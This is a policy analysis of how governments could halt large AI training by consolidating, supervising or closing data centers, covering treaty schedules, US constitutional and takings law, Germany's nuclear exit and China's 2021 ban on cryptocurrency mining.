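Destroying every chip in a building doesn't destroy the models trained on them. A finished model is a file of parameters, also called weights, and a company can keep copies anywhere. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The connection that needed 46 days for the customers' data could copy that file in less than three minutes. A government can order a company to delete its copies, but nobody can prove that it has deleted them all.

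Many developers have also published their weights, which is why Scher and colleagues limit only the further training of existing models. People wouldn't need a large site to run these models, either. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves uninspected. Such a cluster could serve far fewer users than a data center, but it might be enough for a group that wanted to misuse the model.

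Closing a facility can therefore prevent new models and make old ones less widely available, but it can't undo a training run. This is why Scher and colleagues want training to stop before it produces a model that is dangerous to run.

### The 120-day schedule

The MIRI draft avoids most of these steps at the largest sites by converting those sites to supervised use. Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if inspectors can secure them. Clusters below 1,000 have to move into larger facilities. The draft has no general rule for sites in between, except that chips must move if nobody can secure the building.

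Each government must also submit a register of its covered clusters within the 120 days that the draft allows for consolidation, and update it at least every 90 days after that. The facilities must be accessible to inspectors, for example within 12 hours of an international airport. If there are still too many sites to monitor, the technical body can tell a government to combine them further.

The 120 days leave little room for delay. Each move needs 14 days' notice and a receiving site with spare power, cooling and floor space. Scher and colleagues admit that consolidation could take longer if governments had to build new capacity. They hope much of the work would happen before the treaty took effect. Governments would prepare the receiving sites and train staff, while AI companies installed cameras and devices that limit the speed of network connections. Inspectors would then only need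 to check the equipment.

The staged alternative from Scher and colleagues would deal with the largest sites first and give inspectors more time to prepare for the smaller ones. They compare it to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because those were hard to detect. The comparison shows how a temporary exception can last. A ban that began with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents might never reach the small ones if governments lost interest after the first stage.

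### How long chemical weapons factories took

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, set separate deadlines for closing weapons factories and destroying them. A government had 90 days to make its factories inoperable. Inspectors made their first visit between days 90 and 120 to confirm that production had stopped. Destruction had to begin within one year and end within ten, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

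Closure went much faster than destruction. By early 2013, governments had inactivated all 70 factories declared by then but had destroyed or converted only 64, according to IDSA (2013), an Indian defense institute. The number of declared factories rose to 97 after Syria joined later that year. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) reports that by the end of 2018 the organization had certified that governments had destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to permitted uses.

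That was more than 21 years after the treaty took effect. Comparing this with the ten-year deadline is a little unfair, because countries that joined later had later deadlines. But the six unfinished factories in 2013 show that some of the delay came before Syria joined. The weapons themselves took even longer. The United States destroyed the last declared one in July 2023 (OPCW, 2023).

Inspections sometimes continued after demolition or conversion. In 2018, inspectors visited five destroyed Syrian sites to check the plugs that close them off, and tested a remote monitoring system at four of them. India's chemical weapons authority, the NACWC, says seven of the 23 converted factories remain under monitoring. Through 2018, inspectors had spent 9,352 days at 82 production sites, or about 114 days per site. At that rate, the roughly 500 data centers that can supply more than 10 megawatts would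 take about 57,000 inspector-days, a year's work for some 260 people. Supervised data centers would need far more inspection, because their chips keep running.

Chips should be quicker to destroy than chemical factories, since they are small and contain no nerve gas. The political problem could be harder, because few people relied on a chemical weapons factory, while millions use AI services every day. Governments would also argue about who should destroy their chips first. The Chemical Weapons Convention required governments to destroy their production capacity in steps over three periods, so that no country had to give up everything before the others. It also aimed to even out the capacity that countries had left. With AI chips, that would require the United States to destroy most of its much larger stock before China destroyed any, which the US government would be very reluctant to accept.

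### Should governments keep the chips?

Scher and colleagues would keep the chips under supervision because existing chatbots and medical tools depend on them. Keeping the chips would also make the treaty more attractive to join, since only members could legally own large numbers of them. Destroying them would be expensive. At the 2025 price of an H100, replacing the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would cost more than $600 billion, not counting the value of the services they provide.

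The argument for destroying chips rather than supervising them is that it lengthens breakout time. With its chips intact, a supervised site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. If every country had destroyed its chips and closed the factories that make them, a violator would first have to rebuild the supply chain, which would be hard to hide and, Scher and colleagues estimate, might take a decade or more. But they don't think the extra time is clearly worth the cost, because they expect inspectors to be able to track the chips and verify their use.

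Governments could lengthen the breakout time without destroying everything by having inspectors remove the fast connections between groups of chips and store them in another country. A violator would then have to replace the connections before starting a large run. Even if rewiring took only two weeks, other governments would have much longer to react than 28 hours. The MIRI draft also allows a cap on yearly chip production, so that a country can replace old chips without building up a large reserve. A country that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its covered clusters during that time, though a government that had decided to break out might ignore this requirement.

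Scher and colleagues also mention "mutual killswitches", which would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These could ease the breakout time problem considerably if they worked. But neither military would want its rival to be able to disable its computers, and hackers would have a strong incentive to steal the codes.

The estimate of a decade also depends on more than destruction. Chip factories would have to close, or a violator could buy new chips within months. Inspectors would have to find nearly all the existing chips, because a country that had hidden 28,000 H100s might have the largest cluster in the world after everyone else had destroyed theirs.

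Better algorithms could also let the remaining chips train much more capable models. Scher and colleagues say that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time "absent algorithmic advancements". If the threefold annual improvement they cite continued for ten years, training a model as capable as the largest of 2025 would take about 59,000 times fewer operations. Sixteen H100s could then do it in less than a week. Progress may well slow long before that, especially if researchers have few chips for experiments. But a government that destroyed its data centers and left research unrestricted could not count on a decade to respond.

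## Can a government lawfully order closure, and who pays?

Officials can switch off a data center within hours, and its owner can sue the same day. A court would then have to decide whether the officials had the legal power to close it and, separately, whether the government owes the owner money. No American court appears to have ruled on either question for a working AI data center, because the pauses that American governments adopted in 2026 mainly affect sites that aren't running yet.

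### What the pauses of 2026 stop

Governor Hochul's order in New York, the first statewide pause, only withholds new environmental permits. Sites that already have all their permits can go ahead, according to Construction Dive. The Legislature's stricter bill would likewise stop only permits for new sites, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul had not signed or vetoed the bill by November 23 and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

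Texas used access to its electricity grid to hold up new data centers. On August 3, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection. Projects that don't comply will not be connected, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, began its pause on approvals for large sites the same day, and in September Abbott also halted environmental permits. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the permits resumed on November 16, while the grid pause was apparently still in force on November 28. A company with a finished building but no connection could therefore be unable to operate, while one already drawing power could continue.

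Even this limited order was hard to carry out. Watchdog groups noticed that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits during the pause. The agency then shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

In April, Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 307, which would have stopped permits statewide for data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). She supported a temporary moratorium but vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, which hadn't opened but had permits and promised jobs. The project was under contract and had received several permits, according to the Office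 of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

Local governments have acted far more often. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* cites a count of at least one hundred moratoriums, and Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026) describes new ones appearing almost weekly. Some are brief, such as Cleveland's three-month moratorium on new standalone sites and expansions (City of Cleveland, *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers*, 2026). Others are permanent, such as the ban in Groton, Connecticut, on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, which AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* presents as a model. In Lowell, Massachusetts, the council voted for a 360-day moratorium amid a dispute over diesel generators at one data center, but four generators already there may keep running, ConstructConnect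 reports.

None of these measures closes a running site. Chicago's comes nearest, because the noise and pollution rules its mayor ordered in August will apply to existing data centers as well as new ones (DLA Piper, 2026). An operator that couldn't meet them might have to shut down, but one that installed quieter fans and cleaner generators could keep training models of any size.

### Why running sites are usually exempt

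American zoning law normally lets a lawful business stay as a "nonconforming use" when the rules for its land change. Its owner usually can't expand it and may lose the exemption by leaving the site idle for too long. The practice protects people who invested under the old rules, and it makes new rules easier to pass because existing owners have less reason to fight them.

Some states let cities phase out a nonconforming use over several years so that the owner can recover the investment first. A phase-out would suit AI chips, which last two to five years, much better than the buildings, which last decades. Other states forbid the practice or put financial conditions on it. Under a 2023 law, a Texas city that ends such a use must pay the owner or let the business run until it has recovered the investment.

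An unfinished project can have similar protection. The law firm Vorys explains that in some states a developer gains a right to build by filing a complete application or receiving a permit, while other states also require the developer to have spent substantial money in good faith. One company is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, on this basis. It says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt site after the county confirmed that zoning allowed it, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

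Small governments may also back down before a court rules. Hill County, Texas, paused data-center construction and soon faced a federal lawsuit for $100 million (K&L Gates, *Machines Fight Back*, 2026). The developer argued that Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them, and that these don't include imposing a moratorium. The county repealed its pause by June 10 (K&L Gates, *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause*, 2026).

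These protections mostly come from state law and local ordinances. A state legislature can change them, and Congress can override them, so a national closure order would mainly have to satisfy the federal Constitution.

### Which powers could close a site?

A federal statute would be the safest legal basis for closure. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court let Congress ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. A data center that serves customers across the country is a much easier case. Owners might argue that the law singled them out. Columbia Law School expects that argument to fail against special clean-up rules for data centers, because a court would ask only whether the rules are rationally related to a legitimate public purpose. The same lenient test would probably apply to closure.

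State laws can limit closures by state and local governments. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 allows the state's government to restrict the lawful use of privately owned computers only for a compelling reason, and no more than necessary. Congress could override the act.

Emergency powers are faster but easier to challenge. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. To close data centers, a president would need a statute that allowed it. Local emergency powers are also limited. Imperial County, California, used an emergency ordinance to stop what would be the state's largest data center, and WilmerHale reports that the developer is challenging the ordinance because state law requires "a current and immediate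 threat". A judge would probably want evidence that the particular site poses such a threat, though opponents of advanced AI would say that the technology itself does.

Permits give officials power over a site after it opens. AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use* recommends that cities be able to revoke a data center's permit or certificate of occupancy, and criticizes a $1,000 fine in Benton County, Arkansas, as too small to matter to a billion-dollar company. Chicago will attach its new air-pollution conditions to annual certificates of operation, according to Foley & Lardner. But an official who revokes a permit normally has to show that the operator broke a condition, and the operator can often fix the problem and reopen. An environmental agency also could not easily use its general powers to end AI training nationwide, because the Supreme Court said in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022)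 that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a decision of such economic importance.

Cutting off a facility's electricity requires the utility's cooperation. When commissioners in Williams County, North Dakota, voted unanimously to cut power to a $1.9 billion data-center project, the local electric cooperative refused to disconnect the project's second phase and asked a court to clarify the parties' rights, Construction Dive reports. Utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers who pay their bills. Texas has stronger powers over large users. A 2025 law created duties to cut power use at sites of 75 megawatts or more during grid emergencies, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, and Mondaq's *State regulation of data centers* adds that the state may pay for some reductions. These emergencies usually last hours, so using the law to keep a site off for years would probably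 lead to a lawsuit. A site with its own power plant could also keep running.

### Does a ban on computation restrict speech?

AI companies would probably also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A company could argue that training a model is a way of producing expression, and that closing the data center also prevents millions of people from reading the model's output. It could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on newspapers' ink and paper, and argue that chips are just as necessary to an AI company's expression.

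The government's best precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore because prostitution took place there, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent them. The closure targeted the prostitution, and the owner could sell the same books elsewhere. A ban on large training runs would similarly target a physical process, but if it applied nationwide, a company could not move its training runs to another site in the country.

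Courts sometimes allow even a broad restriction if its purpose is unrelated to what people say. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, although about 170 million Americans used it. The justices accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting users' data.

Lawmakers' stated reasons could therefore affect whether courts uphold a closure law. If they cite electricity use or the danger of training a superintelligence, the purpose is unrelated to speech. If they also cite sexual deepfakes, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez do, a company can argue that they dislike what AI systems produce. Hochul raised a similar concern in November 2026, when she vetoed a bill that would have required accuracy warnings on AI systems. She thought it might violate free-speech protections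 because it also covered artistic work. Her own pause on data centers concerns water and electricity, so it is much less open to that objection.

### When closure requires compensation

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". The government has to pay for property it seizes, but it usually doesn't have to pay for restricting what an owner can do with property, unless the restriction is so severe that a court treats it like a seizure. Owners who claim a restriction is that severe generally sue for money, so a closed data center would normally stay closed during the case.

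Several old cases favor the government. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when making beer was legal there. Kansas then banned alcohol, and the brewery's value fell from $10,000 to at most $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because a legislature that stops a harmful use of property hasn't taken the property. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Court let Los Angeles close a working brickyard even though the owner said his land would lose more than 90% of its value.

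The closest precedent for closing a whole industry is the War Production Board's order of October 1942, which closed nonessential gold mines so that miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The order lasted until the summer of 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court denied the owners compensation, stressing that the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, and that wartime regulation often causes heavy losses. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court had required payment for a coal mine that the government took over to prevent a strike, even though the company's managers kept running it.

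Owners have a stronger claim to compensation when a restriction makes their property worthless. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, where he planned to build houses. A 1988 state law prohibited building there, and a trial court found that it had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do.

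Most cases fall between these extremes, and courts decide them with the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it, but the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court considered how much money the owners had lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind their investment, and what kind of action the government had taken. It ruled against the owners, partly because they could continue to run the station as they had for 65 years.

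Courts also apply this test to temporary freezes. In 2002, the Court refused to treat a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, though it suggested that judges should be more skeptical of moratoriums longer than a year. The freeze in Sanders's bill has no end date.

### What the cases imply for AI chips

If the government lets a company keep its chips and serve customers but forbids large training runs, as the MIRI draft does, the company would probably get no compensation for the lost training. It resembles the owners of Grand Central, who could keep their existing business but not build the more valuable one. A company that built its cluster mainly for training would have a stronger claim, especially if it couldn't find enough inference customers.

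The government may also have to compensate owners if it stations inspectors permanently at their facilities. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had to pay farm owners for giving union organizers a right to enter their land, even though the organizers could come for only three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections that are a condition of a permit. Lawmakers would therefore be wise to license large clusters and make inspection a condition of the license.

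If the government closes the site but lets the owner sell the chips, the land still has some value, unlike Lucas's, because the building has a grid connection and could house ordinary servers. The chips may also keep much of their value if foreign buyers want them. Sanders's export ban could therefore be expensive, because it would remove most of the resale market and strengthen the owners' claims for compensation.

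It is harder to predict how a court would treat an order to destroy the chips. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees because they spread a disease to nearby apple orchards. The owners received $100 toward the cost of removal and nothing for the trees' value. The majority in *Lucas* also remarked that owners of movable property should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only economic use is sale. AI chips are movable property, but their owners mostly use them rather than sell them, so the remark doesn't clearly apply.

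The government would almost certainly have to pay for any chips it seized. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that federal officials couldn't demand part of a farmer's raisin crop without paying for it. Taking over private clusters for a government AI project would therefore cost the government more than closing them.

A close case could depend on when the company built its site and why the government closed it. A company that built in 2023 had little reason to expect closure, while one that started after Congress received a closure bill took a known risk. A judge who accepted that training could cause a catastrophe would see the data center as a much more dangerous version of Mugler's brewery. If the judge considered that danger speculative, the site might look like a lawful business that the government had encouraged with tax breaks and then destroyed.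 A federal law that closed sites without seizing anything would probably survive most claims, but companies would pursue those claims for years because the sums are so large.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany closed expensive, working nuclear reactors and later paid for some of the losses. In late 2010, its parliament extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. It reversed course after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Eight reactors closed permanently that year, and the other nine had to close no later than 2022.

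Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in December 2016 that the nuclear exit was mostly lawful. It held that the state hadn't expropriated the companies, because it hadn't acquired their property for itself. But the companies were entitled to some payment for two kinds of loss. A 2002 law had promised each reactor a fixed amount of future electricity production, and two companies could no longer use all of theirs. Some companies had also invested in their reactors during the few months when the longer lifetimes were law. The companies got nothing for losing the 12 extra years of operation.

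Parliament's first attempt to set the payments failed in court in 2020. In March 2021, the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion to four companies, including €1.4 billion to the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE. The litigation lasted ten years and delayed the payment, but the reactors that closed in 2011 stayed closed throughout.

The promised production figures made the German losses fairly easy to calculate. An American data center has no such quota, so estimating its lost income would require guessing future demand for AI.

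### Claims by foreign investors

Vattenfall had also claimed €4.7 billion before an international tribunal in Washington under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. It dropped the claim as part of the settlement. Many investment treaties also let foreign companies bypass national courts and ask arbitrators for damages. These treaties typically require governments to compensate investors for expropriation and forbid unfair treatment, such as breaking a specific promise on which the investor relied.

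The United States would face this risk from only some investors. Its trade agreements with South Korea and Singapore allow such claims, but it has no comparable treaty with Japan or the United Arab Emirates, and Canadian investors lost most of their access when a new trade agreement replaced NAFTA. Under the standard American treaty text, nondiscriminatory rules to protect public safety don't count as indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances. By the end of 2024, no tribunal had ordered the United States to pay damages in such a case.

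Countries with older treaties and many foreign-owned data centers are more exposed to investors' claims, though they can win too. In 2016, a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim over Uruguay's strict rules for cigarette packs and accepted that the rules protected public health. Governments that joined a worldwide ban could also agree to block claims by one another's investors. Most European Union countries did something similar in 2020, when they agreed to cancel the investment treaties among themselves.

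### How large could the bill be?

Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which allows a rough estimate for the United States. If three-quarters of the chips are there, and each cost about $31,000 (the 2025 price of an H100) and needs 1.2 kilowatts, the US chips cost about $470 billion and draw 18 gigawatts. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment would add about $200 billion if they cost $11 million per megawatt. At these prices, the $20 billion data center that xAI announced for Mississippi in January 2026 would hold about 450,000 H100s.

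What the government would owe depends on what a court or Congress decided to cover:

| What the government pays for | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because courts treat the closure as regulation | $0 |
| The chips, at half their original price because of age | $235 billion |
| The chips at half price and half the cost of the buildings | $335 billion |
| Everything at its original cost | $670 billion |

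The third estimate is more than a hundred times Germany's settlement and about 5% of annual federal spending. All of these figures could be too low. Most AI chips are quite new, so half price may undervalue them, and companies keep buying more. Just compensation is based on market value, which may exceed what the owner spent on a profitable site with long contracts, although courts usually don't award lost future profits.

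Congress could lower the cost of closure by freezing chip purchases first and closing the sites later. If chips lose a fifth of their original price each year, and their ages are spread evenly from zero to five years, a two-year freeze without replacements would cut their value from $235 billion to about $85 billion. But training on existing chips would continue for those two years, which someone who fears superintelligence might find unacceptable.

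Closure would also cost utilities or their other customers money. Utilities have built power lines for particular data centers and expect to recover the cost over many years. In Ohio, data centers of 25 megawatts or more must pay for most of the electrical capacity they reserve and pay a fee if they leave early, according to Columbia Law School. If the government ordered the closure, the company would argue that it shouldn't have to pay the fee, and other electricity customers might cover the remaining cost of the lines. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke already advises companies with projects in Texas to check what their contracts say about changes in the law.

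Someone must also pay to clear the site. Columbia Law School recommends that governments require owners to post a bond before construction, as they do for oil and gas wells, so that the money is available even if the owner goes bankrupt. For sites already running, a government would have to require the bond well before it announced a closure, while the owner could still afford one.

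## What happened when governments banned cryptocurrency mining?

No government has yet closed working AI data centers on a large scale, but several have tried to close cryptocurrency mines. These mines also house many expensive computers and use a lot of electricity, so the attempts to close them are the closest test so far of what a closure order can achieve.

Bitcoin miners' computers guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test. The miner who finds that number adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new bitcoins as payment. The software adjusts the test's difficulty so that someone passes about every ten minutes, so anyone can estimate from the current difficulty how many guesses all the world's miners make each second. This total is the hashrate, usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

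### How China closed its mines

In April 2021, about 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining took place in China, according to Cambridge University figures reported in the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2021). In May, a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on mining and trading because of the financial risks. Inner Mongolia, a coal-rich region with many cryptocurrency mines, ordered them to shut down.

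Sichuan province, which had about a tenth of the country's mining capacity, followed in mid-June. Caixin (2021) reported that documents circulated online named 26 projects that officials had already inspected, and that one set a June 25 deadline for finishing the inspections and cutting off the power. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported that power companies had only until Sunday, June 20. Local governments were to find any other mines through a "dragnet-style investigation". A former miner told reporters that they had "closed everything".

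Detailed national rules followed only on September 3, when China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and ten other bodies issued a notice that banned new mines and required existing ones to leave the business. The notice also barred power producers, especially small hydroelectric plants, from supplying mines through the grid or over private lines, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). Mines still buying electricity during the phase-out had to pay a surcharge. Sichuan set it at 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour on top of a normal business rate of 0.6 to 0.8 yuan, which roughly quadrupled the price.

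Courts helped by refusing to enforce mining contracts. After one such case, a Beijing court alerted the planning commission in Sichuan, which had the mines involved demolished. Those mines had apparently survived the June inspections.

### Where the machines went

The worldwide hashrate fell immediately. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, puts the drop in June 2021 at 38%. That was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, so nearly all Chinese miners seem to have switched off within a few weeks of each other.

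Fourteen of the largest mining companies moved more than two million machines out of China in the following months, according to a Financial Times count described in Tom's Hardware's *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*. Notebookcheck, citing the same investigation, reports that 205,000 machines went to Russia, 87,849 to Kazakhstan and 87,200 to the United States. These add up to less than a fifth of the two million, so they don't show where most of the machines ended up.

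The Bitcoin network's computing power had almost recovered by late December 2021 and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The ban greatly reduced mining in China but reduced it worldwide for no more than about half a year. The school also cites research that the ban made Bitcoin's carbon footprint worse, although China had given carbon emissions as a reason for it.

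An AI ban in one country would have the same weakness if owners could ship their chips abroad. This is an argument for the export ban in Sanders's bill.

### Did Chinese mining ever stop?

The Cambridge centre's figures for China look strange. They show a share of zero in July and August 2021 and 22.3% in September.

The centre estimated where mining took place from data supplied by mining pools, because it can't observe locations directly. Most miners join these pools, which combine their guesses and divide the winnings. Four pools gave the centre their customers' approximate locations, and the centre assumed that the rest of the network was spread across countries in the same way. Because the pools' locations were based on internet addresses, the centre would count a miner in China as foreign if the miner connected through a foreign relay, such as a virtual private network (VPN).

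The centre doubts that miners could have found or built so many secret sites within a month. It thinks a substantial number of miners kept running all summer behind foreign relays, then felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Miners also earn more through nearby relays, because a correct guess that arrives late may earn nothing.

Data for Germany and Ireland provide some evidence that mining in China was recorded as being elsewhere. The centre knows of no significant mining in either country, yet its data put 9.2% of the world's total there in August 2021. If all of that was really in China, China's share never fell below about 9%. The two countries still had 5% in January 2022, and counting that as Chinese would raise China's share for the month from 21% to 26%.

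The method can also overstate Chinese mining, because it counts a foreign miner who uses a Chinese relay as Chinese. Three of the four pools started in China, so the Chinese share of their customers may have been higher than that of the network as a whole. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out. The 38% fall in the worldwide hashrate is much better evidence that large sites closed, because a machine's guesses count toward the total even if it uses a relay.

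The figures for late 2025 come from a different source, the mining-services company Luxor, which publishes the Hashrate Index. *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* says that the index's estimates combine data from mining pools with data on trade in mining machines and the use of certain control software. The *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* for the last quarter of 2025 puts China at 14.1% of global hashrate, third after the United States and Russia. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* for the third quarter of 2026 puts it at 12.2%.

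| Period | China's share | Hashrate in China | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | not given | Cambridge centre |
| April 2021 | 46% | about 70 EH/s | Cambridge centre |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge centre |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge centre |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s | Cambridge centre |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Luxor |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Luxor |

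The figure of 70 EH/s for April 2021 is based on a world total of about 150 EH/s, close to the level that January. Because the two organizations use different methods, the drop from 21% to 14% may not be real. China's share had also been falling for well over a year before the ban, so the ban doesn't explain the whole decline from 2019.

The amounts are less encouraging for enforcers than the shares. Taken at face value, they suggest that the ban had removed a little over 40% of Chinese mining by January 2022, but that by late 2025 the country's miners were making twice as many guesses per second as before the ban. Their power use grew much less, if at all, because newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity. If the machines in use in mid-2026 need 25 joules per trillion guesses, which is plausible for a mixture of new and older models, illegal mining in China, at 115 EH/s,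 takes about 2.9 gigawatts. That is as much power as 24 sites with 100,000 H100s each would need, at about 120 megawatts per site.

### How officials looked for the remaining mines

Some of the remaining mines were tiny, and officials found them through their internet connections. Fortune (2021) reports that in the autumn of 2021, Jiangsu province traced illegal mining to about 4,500 internet addresses, about a fifth of them belonging to public institutions. The miners were using 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. If that total covers all the addresses, each drew about 2.4 kilowatts on average, which is less than a single modern mining machine needs. Satellite images and utility monitoring would not have revealed mines this small, but a miner has to stay in contact with a mining pool, and investigators could trace that connection to an address and an electricity account.

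Officials also made data centers responsible for their customers. In 2022, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told operators to check their own and their customers' machines for mining, and to sign a pledge that they took no part in it. Companies that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

Large mines were harder to deal with when local officials protected them. In 2017 Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, helped arrange a $1.69 billion deal for a "supercomputer computing service center" there that turned out to be a large mine, according to TechNode (2021). Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site that quotes Chinese state media, says the company behind it ran about 160,000 machines and used a tenth of the city's electricity, and that Xiao had officials falsify the statistics.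 In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for taking bribes and helping the miners, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023).

The scheme began well before the national ban, but it shows a weakness in any search that relies on power records. The local government knew about the site and controlled the figures that Beijing would have used to find it.

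Some of today's mining may have similar protection. A machine that makes 200 trillion guesses a second and draws 3.5 kilowatts earned about $6.40 a day at mid-2026 prices, while Sichuan's surcharge alone would come to around $23 a day. Anyone still mining there at a profit is almost certainly not paying the surcharge, either because the power comes from outside the grid or because someone has classified the site as something other than a mine.

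Much of the remaining activity is probably in Xinjiang, a huge, thinly populated region with cheap energy. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported suppliers' claims that brokers were sending large batches of machines there throughout 2025, but could not confirm them. It also mentions anonymous posts about police raids and the seizure of hundreds of thousands of machines. Philpot says that enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing China's capacity. Luxor's figures fit that account, showing China's hashrate falling by about a fifth between late 2025 and mid-2026, more than twice as fast as the world total.

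### Kazakhstan, Iran, Venezuela and New York

Kazakhstan welcomed many of the miners who left China, and its share of the worldwide hashrate reached 18% in August 2021. It soon ran short of electricity. Xive, a mining company, closed a mine in the south of the country that November (McGregor, 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*). BitFuFu had shipped 80,000 machines there from China before deciding to move servers to North America, according to Forkast. The government never banned mining outright, but it rationed electricity, raised taxes and pursued unregistered miners. By mid-2026 the country had about 15 EH/s, down from a peak of 27. The worldwide hashrate had grown fivefold since January 2022, so Kazakhstan's share was below 2%. This decline was steeper than China's over the same years, although the power shortage may explain it better than the government's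 rules.

Iran banned all mining for four months in the summer of 2021 to relieve its grid, but the Cambridge figures still show 3.75 EH/s of mining there in August. In early 2026, American and Israeli strikes damaged the country's energy system, and the authorities began emergency power cuts. Philpot reports that Iran's hashrate dropped from about 9 to 2 EH/s and had not recovered by the summer.

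Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban in May 2026, and its hashrate rose from about 5 EH/s to 6 EH/s that quarter. Philpot's explanation is that the state runs most of the mines, on power the national grid can't use, while the police pursue private miners who draw on the residential grid. A government that bans deep-learning facilities could exempt its own in the same way, and only outside inspectors would have a reason to object.

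New York's measure was far narrower. In November 2022, Governor Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on new and renewed air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply cryptocurrency mines directly. It did not affect mines that bought electricity from the grid, or plants that had already applied for their permits. Like the pause on data centers that she ordered in 2026, it limited growth but did not close any existing facilities.

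### How far does training resemble mining?

China's experience suggests that a determined government can shut most large computing sites within weeks, because they have addresses and large power connections that the power company can cut. However, China's government has much more control over utilities than an American government does. In North Dakota, for example, the electric cooperative refused to cut off a data center. Mines are also unusually easy to switch off. Ethan Vera, an executive at Luxor whom Philpot quotes, says that they "can power down in an instant", which the AI sites replacing them can't yet do. Hardly anyone outside the business notices when a mine shuts down, whereas hospitals and companies may depend on an AI data center.

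The small mining sites that remain are a worse guide to training, because mining is easy to divide among many sites. Each machine makes its own guesses and sends only short messages, so an owner can spread 10,000 machines over a hundred sheds and lose very little. Dividing a training cluster this way would slow it down badly with ordinary methods, because its chips exchange so much data. Researchers are working on training methods that need less communication, and if they succeed, the two cases would be more alike.

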